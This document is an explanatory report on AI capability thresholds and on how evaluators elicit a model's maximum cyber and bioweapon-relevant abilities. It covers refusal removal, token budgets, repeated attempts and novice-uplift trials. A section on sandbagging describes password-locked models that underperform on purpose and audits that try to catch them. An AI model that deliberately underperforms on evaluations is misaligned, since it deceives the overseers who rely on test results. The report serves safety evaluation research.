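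Unlike the novice, a criminal group may already be able to do all this or hire someone who can. It is more likely to lack skilled labour, and automation would let the same group attack more companies for less money. Meta's scenario reflects this by specifying an attack that costs much less than services on the black market, takes little time, or both.

Meta's example of the ability needed is solving complex "capture-the-flag" challenges as reliably as a professional. These are hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that such puzzles give the model an explicit goal, while a real attacker's situation is more ambiguous. The model may also have seen published solutions during training. A *cyber range*, a simulated computer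 network for practising or testing attacks, is more realistic because the agent has to connect several stages of an attack, but it may have no defenders trying to stop the agent.

Neither test directly gives the price comparison in Meta's scenario. An evaluator would have to add up the cost of every attempt, including the failures, divide the total by the number of successful attacks, and compare the result with what criminals charge for the same service. A model that succeeds only one time in ten could still appeal to a criminal group if each attempt cost a few dollars and failures went unnoticed.

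The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing models on several bottlenecks in cyberattacks and comparing the help they give on each with what other available resources offer. These bottlenecks are planning an attack, discovering a *zero-day* (a flaw unknown to the software's maker), writing complex malware, gaining greater access within a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. The Forum says developers should weigh the results together, but concedes that it is still unclear which combination would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

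Meta has committed to stopping development if its safeguards prove insufficient, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios. On a strict reading, this condition could exclude the criminal group. If the group could already hire people to carry out the attack, the model wouldn't uniquely enable it, even if it made the attack far cheaper.

### What the companies' thresholds require

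Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds differently. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's wording for cyber thresholds as of January 2026.

| Threshold | Actor named | Number given | Action once crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds | None | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ones |
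| Anthropic, new types of chemical or biological weapon | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Only as illustrations, such as "millions of dollars" in funding | Apply at least the same protections to more uses |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | None | Secure the model before deployment |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | No one | None | Secure the model before deployment |
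| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | No one | None | Halt further development |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | No one | None | Safeguards it "may include" |

Unlike the biological thresholds in the table, the cyber thresholds don't specify a type of user. OpenAI's High level for hacking covers a model that removes bottlenecks to larger-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its Critical level includes finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. An evaluator can build a test from either description without choosing a user. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is harder to test because it depends on whether a model provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind also covers CBRN weapons, but Stelling and colleagues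 found that the company did not define "severe harm" and set only one level for most risks.

The Frontier Model Forum sees agreement across the industry on two cyber thresholds: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can run a complete attack without human intervention. Its own table of company thresholds shows clearer agreement on automation than on help for non-experts. Of the six companies listed, only Amazon and Microsoft specify the attacker's level of skill, and Amazon's attacker is "moderately skilled". Nearly all the companies treat the discovery of zero-days as a sign of serious danger. The Forum also says the frameworks generally neglect highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who might do the most harm. Microsoft's highest level is an exception.

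The Forum's table includes a cyber threshold for Anthropic, taken from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The July 2026 version of the policy has no such threshold. Anthropic's generally available models still block most cybersecurity work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), but outsiders can't tell from the 2026 policy how much hacking ability would oblige the company to keep those protections.

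Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead in models that can automate AI research and can't make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

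### How few thresholds have numbers

Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One or two researchers made the first judgements, and two others checked them for consistency. A company got 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 100% for an exemplary commitment.

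Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the group's best practices would have scored 54%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for capability or other signs of risk, because they mostly used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". No company scored above 10% on measurable standards for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

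These grades apply to documents, so a company with good private practices could score badly. A company could also score well with a precise threshold that it had set far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI graded is no longer in force. But readers can easily check the finding about numbers against the documents' wording, and Anthropic's 2026 policy still has no numerical test result for biological weapons.

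Some companies put numbers on the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. An evaluator can't use these figures, or those in California's law, as a pass mark.

### Why developers prefer words

Anthropic gives practical reasons for not fixing tests and pass marks in advance. When it dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, it said that they might miss new risks or trigger warnings well before a model was dangerous, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It now prefers to require a strong overall argument for safety. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and recommends that third parties eventually decide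 which arguments are adequate.

This flexibility can make a company more cautious. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. Under a fixed pass mark, a model just below the line would have counted as safe, even if the test was doubtful. But the same flexibility would let a less careful company explain away a bad result, and outsiders would have no agreed figure to challenge it with.

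Developers are more willing to define a threshold with a number when they can observe the quantity in their own work. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic has a similar threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, though it has revised the definition repeatedly and calls it difficult to put into practice. Nobody can observe how many biological attacks a model would cause, so there is a stronger case for describing that threshold in words.

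A company can test its safeguards by counting how often jailbreaks succeed, and could promise not to release a highly capable model until the rate fell below a stated figure. To make the figure meaningful, the company would also have to publish how skilled the testers were, how many attempts they made and how much time they had.

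## How do evaluators find the most a model can do?

The score that a developer compares with a threshold depends on both the model and how the evaluator ran the test. The usual ways to elicit a model's best performance are to remove its refusals, write better prompts, supply tools, give it more time and more attempts, and train it further. The AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computation would have. An evaluator who skips elicitation could therefore wrongly place a model below a threshold.

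CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is an example of how a government runs such tests. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that a configuration error was not lowering the model's performance.

### Removing refusals

CAISI tested the American models' capability with system-level filters off but trained-in refusals active, so any task that a model refused could have lowered its score. Refusals probably lowered GLM-5.2's score less, since it refused none of the exploit-development tasks in CAISI's separate test of safeguards. The American models' lead in hacking may therefore be somewhat larger than the one CAISI measured.

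Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that earn a reward. Rewarding compliance brought refusals close to zero without making the model worse at general science questions. After this and some extra training in biology, gpt-oss scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Removing refusals did not raise its scores on hacking tests, because the ordinary version had never refused those tasks.

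If only a model's filters are switched off, the model may still refuse tasks, which can make an evaluator's results hard to interpret. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, had a week's access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with their biology filters off. The model rarely refused SecureBio's knowledge questions, but it refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest.

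SecureBio could count each refusal as a zero, which understates capability, or leave refusals out of the average, which can skew the score. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in one test about human pathogens and beat GPT-5.5 on the rest, but the rest may have been easier. GPT-5.5 also sometimes said it was refusing and then gave a partly correct answer, so it wasn't always clear what counted as a refusal.

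A version of the model trained without refusals avoids most of this. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early study of GPT-4 in which the company gave its expert participants a research-only version of this kind, which answered directly. The company also trained participants in how to get good answers from a model.

### Prompts, tools and agent software

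Small changes in wording can change a score. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to lay out each response as an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt, although it contained no mathematical advice.

Agent software, often called a scaffold, connects a model to its tools. CAISI used a standard design called ReAct, in which the model reasons about what to do, takes an action such as running a program, reads the result and continues. More elaborate software can split a job into parts, keep notes or pass work to other copies of the model. New agent software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% in the flaw-exploiting test that Barnett and Thiergart describe. CAISI's scores on a popular programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it thinks differences in prompts, agent software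 and budget are the likely cause.

A tool helps only if it supplies something the model lacks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's gains in biology to web browsing and the removal of refusals. On hacking puzzles, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model could also have cheated by looking up solutions online, so the researchers blocked websites that contained them.

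Evaluators who try many prompts and tools can end up tuning them to the test. In a checklist, the AI Security Institute asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the development of a method. The researchers also record what failed so that colleagues don't repeat it.

### Token budgets

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent can use, because long runs cost money. If the agent reaches the cap before finishing, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the agent was making progress.

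In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these caps for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. When an agent's working memory began to fill up, the software replaced the older part of the record with a summary so the agent could continue. The table shows the average gains on the five benchmarks that don't test hacking.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
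|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

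The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Tokens still matter in programming, where the gains were small because the usual budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

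Results from hacking tests fit that explanation. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular in which agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

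A low token cap can also hide how fast models are improving. AISI measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. The best recent models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and of about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year of releases, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

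AISI still uses the 2.5 million cap for some comparisons, though it acknowledges that the cap and its simple agent software understate what models can do. Without the cap, the models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate the task length at which they start to fail. A test designed to compare models over time may therefore be a poor measure of the most that any of them can do.

Token budgets from different institutes are hard to compare. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens for each capture-the-flag task, and AISI has allowed 50 million tokens for similar tasks, but CAISI gives full weight only to the tokens a model writes. It adds 23% of the distinct tokens the model reads and 2% of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. The repeats add up quickly because agents reread their own history at every step. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct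 ones, rereading them until the total read reaches 20 million, would use 100,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 592,000 weighted tokens, well within CAISI's budget. For exploit development, CAISI instead limited each task to 300 messages.

### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can often try again. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

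1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The second term is the probability that every try fails. With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, it is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the model has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula applies to a single task and can be badly misleading when used on a benchmark average. A model might average 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case ten tries at each task would leave its score at 10%.

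Evaluators don't know *p*, so they estimate the result from repeated runs. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use a standard method for this. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimate for *k* tries is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. For example, if 3 of 12 runs succeed, there are 495 ways to choose 4 runs, and 126 of them contain only failures. The estimate for four tries is therefore about 75%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the simpler formula would give 68%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

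Whether an attacker can use all these tries depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-funded attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many, because nobody sees the failures. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention. Failed attempts can also change the target, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues allow only one try against targets that an attacker can't reset.

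The attacker also has to recognise a success. This is usually easy with an exploit but harder with a biology question, where a wrong answer can look much like a right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even the smaller gain overstates what a real user would get, because it counts any correct answer the model submitted, whereas a user would have to pick one. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of a model vote on the answers to a multiple-choice biology test, and the scores didn't improve.

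### Further training

Extra training can take little computing power or a great deal. Wei and colleagues gave an imagined attacker computing power equivalent to running one specialised AI chip for eight hours. The attacker could spend it on more tries, longer attempts, prompts that the model rewrote after failing, training on the model's own successes, or changes to how the agent worked. Within that budget, and without a stronger model or outside expertise, the attacker could raise the agent's success on hacking puzzles written for high-school students by more than 40% relative to the starting score.

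Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing, and they gave gpt-oss extra training using OpenAI's own methods. In biology, the model then beat the experts on some tests, but it still fell well short of them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. In hacking, training made little difference to its score on professional-level puzzles, and none of the other methods they tried added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed in ordinary ways, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and stopping too early.

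These results conflict less than they seem to. Wei and colleagues started with a weaker model and easier puzzles, which left more room for quick gains. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so the later hacking practice probably added less.

### CAISI's scoring model

CAISI combines scores from different benchmarks using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model succeeds at the task is

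*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

When a model's capability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, the model has an even chance of success. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e<sup>θ − δ</sup>, so they grow tenfold when θ rises by about 2.3, an increase CAISI calls 400 points. A 400-point increase raises an even chance (odds of 1 to 1) to 91% (10 to 1), a 10% chance to about 53%, and a 1% chance to about 9%.

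CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks to produce its overall scale, and built a separate scale for hacking. The method lets CAISI compare models that haven't all been tested on the same benchmarks. It also let CAISI estimate one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking scores from a subset of the tasks.

The formula assumes that only general capability makes a task harder for one model than for another, which can't be quite right when models have different strengths. It also has no term for refusals, prompts or budgets. If a model fails a task because it refused or ran out of tokens, its estimated capability falls just as it would if the task had been too hard.

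### Signs that a score is too low

The clearest sign of under-elicitation is a score that is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score *y* at the cap with the score at half the cap:

slope = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log<sub>10</sub> 2

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat a slope below 1 as weak remaining growth. A model that scored 57% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million would have a slope of about 10, so 60% would be a poor estimate of its limit. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined still had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens.

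A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because a time limit or poor memory management can flatten it, as well as a limit in the model's ability. It can also mean different things for different models. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, the curves for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

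Evaluators can also check whether a model fails mainly on the longest tasks, which may mean its token budget was too small. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and none of the models AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

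Reading the record of an attempt can reveal simpler problems. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made basic errors with its tools, such as indenting a program incorrectly. A competent user would fix such a mistake in seconds, so an evaluator learns little about the model's knowledge of biology from a failure it causes.

Irregular suggests using the cost per success, with failed attempts included, to decide when to stop. This cost is high at small budgets because short attempts rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for estimating what an attack would cost, though a larger budget might reveal harder tasks that the model can do.

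### When a model may be underperforming on purpose

All these checks become less reliable if the model is sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). Researchers study this by training models to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. The password reveals the hidden ability, so researchers know how much a good elicitation method should recover.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team try to identify those two. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly using prompts, records of the models' answers and measurements of their internal activity. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

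Training recovered hidden ability much more reliably than it showed which models were hiding it. Training a model repeatedly on one correct worked example restored full performance in both underperforming models on the tasks where they had been holding back, though the investigators ran out of time during the contest and tried this on the second model only afterwards. That model's score rose by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training evidently did more than remove the underperformance. Models that weren't holding back sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case, so a jump after training doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose.

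The worked example had to come from the test on which the model underperformed. When one model underperformed on a single test, training it on other tests recovered almost none of the missing performance. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help either.

Results from password-locked models may not carry over to a model that hides its ability for reasons of its own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that hidden abilities in earlier test models were too easy to recover, so recovering them may show only that the locks were weak. It proposes models whose hidden abilities are harder to recover through prompting and further training. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their locked models may have been unusually easy to unlock. Both underperforming models in their main contest came from the same original model.

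Evaluators can act on a test result without settling whether the model is underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself, which corrects both deliberate underperformance and ordinary under-elicitation. The evaluator can then use the higher score. This works only if someone can supply a correct example, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write one for a kind of software flaw that humans haven't discovered. If an evaluator suspects deliberate underperformance and can't train it out, a low score can't support a claim that the model is safe.

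### Does maximal elicitation overstate the danger?

Few misusers could do everything an evaluator can. A novice with an ordinary subscription can't switch off a developer's filters, and probably couldn't build agent software or check whether a model's advice was right. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who used language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, reports that the best model on its own often did better than the novices using models. The model's own score was therefore a poor estimate of what those novices would achieve with it.

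The objection is much weaker for methods that require only money. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance in simulated network attacks by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill. In AISI's tests with Irregular, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

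Evaluators must also consider what people who misuse models will be able to do later. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement required specialists to design new agent software, but once such software is published, others can use it without understanding how it was made. Tokens also tend to get cheaper. A test of only what a novice can manage on release day could be out of date within months. The AI Security Institute sees maximal elicitation partly as an inexpensive way to forecast what future models will do.

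Better software won't remove every obstacle, however, such as a novice's lack of hands-on laboratory experience or a bank's practice of locking an account after several failed logins. A maximum score is good evidence about whether an ability exists and might spread, but weak evidence about how many people could use it today.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest measuring performance across the whole range of budgets, because results at low budgets better reflect what poorly funded misusers could do, and results at high budgets what well-funded ones could do. The AI Security Institute adds that misusers differ in technical skill and subject knowledge as well as computing power. An evaluator could therefore test a model once with a plain prompt and a small budget, and again with everything available. If it crosses a threshold only in the second test, the developer of a closed model has some time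 to strengthen its safeguards, and can repeat the first test as tools improve. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it should base its decision on the second test.

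## What do tests of biological capability show?

Evaluators test models' biological weapons capability with proxy tasks, some of which resemble the real work more closely than others. Written questions about biology resemble it least, followed by troubleshooting a failed experiment, writing a laboratory protocol and using biological design software. Trials in which people do physical laboratory work resemble it most. Models now outscore experts on most of the written tests, but the evidence that they help untrained people do laboratory work is much weaker.

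### Knowledge questions

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, about subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set. Models first beat that score in early 2024, and the best later beat it by about 60% in relative terms, which implies a score of roughly 61%.

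SecureBio's hardest knowledge test, World-Class Bio, has 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could be expected to answer. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. Many of the experts answered only some of the questions, so their individual scores can be erratic. For example, the only person who beat GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio had answered just two questions.

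These tests give the model a well-formed question in technical language. A novice would have to work out what to ask and then judge whether the answer was right.

### Troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test, also from SecureBio, is closer to laboratory work. Its 322 questions describe practical problems in virology experiments, sometimes with an image. Each lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues.

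OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in early 2025, higher than 94% of the virologists. SecureBio (2026) measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than all of the virologists. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own run.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers that test and three others that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model has reached its High threshold, which means giving novices meaningful help with known threats. OpenAI set a warning score for each test based on how well experts do.

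| Test | Questions | Warning score | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

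Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a procedure and seldom write down. Astra exceeded the warning score on the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, which added the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60. Counting refusals this way gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. It also means that a model trained to refuse more often can appear more capable, and OpenAI attributes some large jumps in its scores mostly to such training.

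Astra's result on published protocols is harder to explain. The model fell well short of the warning score even with every refusal counted as correct, but AISI found that every frontier model it tested in 2025 beat experts at troubleshooting, and that the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. The choice of expert baseline may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI's 54% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. But whether models troubleshoot better than experts evidently also depends on which questions the evaluator asks.

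AISI also tests models on photos like those a novice might take in a laboratory, such as pictures of bacterial colonies in a dish. Models first beat experts on these tests in mid-2025. As in the other troubleshooting tests, someone has already noticed the problem and recorded the relevant details before the model is asked for help.

### From the model's score to the user's

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's ability an untrained person can use. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, and each worked either with models or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

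Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3%, experts scored 32.5%, and the best model working alone scored 49.2%.

The study's main result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds (success divided by failure), not of success rates. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The gain is large, but novices with models still got most answers wrong.

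The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices with models scored 53% and those without them scored 58%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where models might have helped most. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence about whether models help with this task.

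### Writing a protocol

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and writing one requires planning the whole procedure. AISI scores protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential and wouldn't work. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. A language model does the grading, which could introduce errors, but AISI checked the scores by carrying out some of the protocols in a laboratory.

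AISI then asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The practical meaning of that ratio depends on how often people succeed without a model. If 10% do, their odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 0.52, and converting back gives

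0.52 / (1 + 0.52) ≈ 34%

If 50% succeed without a model, their odds of success are 1. The odds with a model are then 4.7, which means a success rate of 4.7 / 5.7, or about 82%.

| Success rate without a model | Success rate with 4.7 times the odds | Range given by the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% to 7.4% |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models make success "almost five times more likely". AISI's figure of 4.7 is an odds ratio, so this would be nearly right only if almost everyone without a model failed. If half of them succeeded, using a model would make success about 1.6 times as likely. The article also said that AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the 4.7 refers to written protocols.

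AISI published the ratio without either group's success rate or the number of participants beside it, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies. The width of the interval suggests the study had at least about 260 participants, assuming it is a standard 95% interval from two equal groups and each person wrote one protocol. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its practical size remains unclear.

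*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two earlier studies of planning that found much less than AISI did. OpenAI compared GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone, using 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. It found at most a mild improvement with GPT-4, which could have been due to chance. The research organisation RAND asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without an AI model. AISI may have found more because it tested better models, but the three studies also set different tasks and scored them differently.

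A person who writes a feasible protocol may still be unable to carry it out in the lab or to recognise when a step has failed.

### Biological design tools

Some biology software predicts how a protein will fold or proposes new proteins and DNA sequences. Using it well normally takes specialist training, so evaluators test whether a language model working as an agent can operate it for the user.

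SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol scientific papers describing biological AI tools and asked it to rebuild the tools. On average, the rebuilt versions achieved 82% of the originals' published performance. In a protein-design test, the model refused the highest-level planning but had the best results of any model SecureBio had tried on every task it attempted.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In another task, the agent has to design sequences that this software would miss. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals set a new record, using a known method that SecureBio considers inconvenient in practice. The release version refused the task, so an ordinary user who asked for this help would have got almost none of it.

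Models do less well at predicting how biology will behave. OpenAI uses four tests of this ability as signs that a model may have reached its Critical threshold, which includes helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats. The tests use safe or existing laboratory data, much of it unpublished. In one, a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, above the 0.29 of a simple baseline but below OpenAI's warning score of 0.60. Astra also scored below the warning level on the other three tests, including when OpenAI used a version that did not refuse requests. The warning scores are provisional, and OpenAI set them for three of the four tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

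OpenAI is retiring an older test of protein design because the name of a file setting gave some versions of the model a clue to the number of correct answers. Astra scored zero on that test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, so the clue did not produce high scores, but it shows how a biology test can measure something other than skill in biology.

Software tests can extend partly into the laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory checks in which a robot running programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequence. They also note that nobody has published a complete demonstration of AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory.

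### Novices at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices do physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

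The participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers chose success at all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) as the main outcome.

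Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

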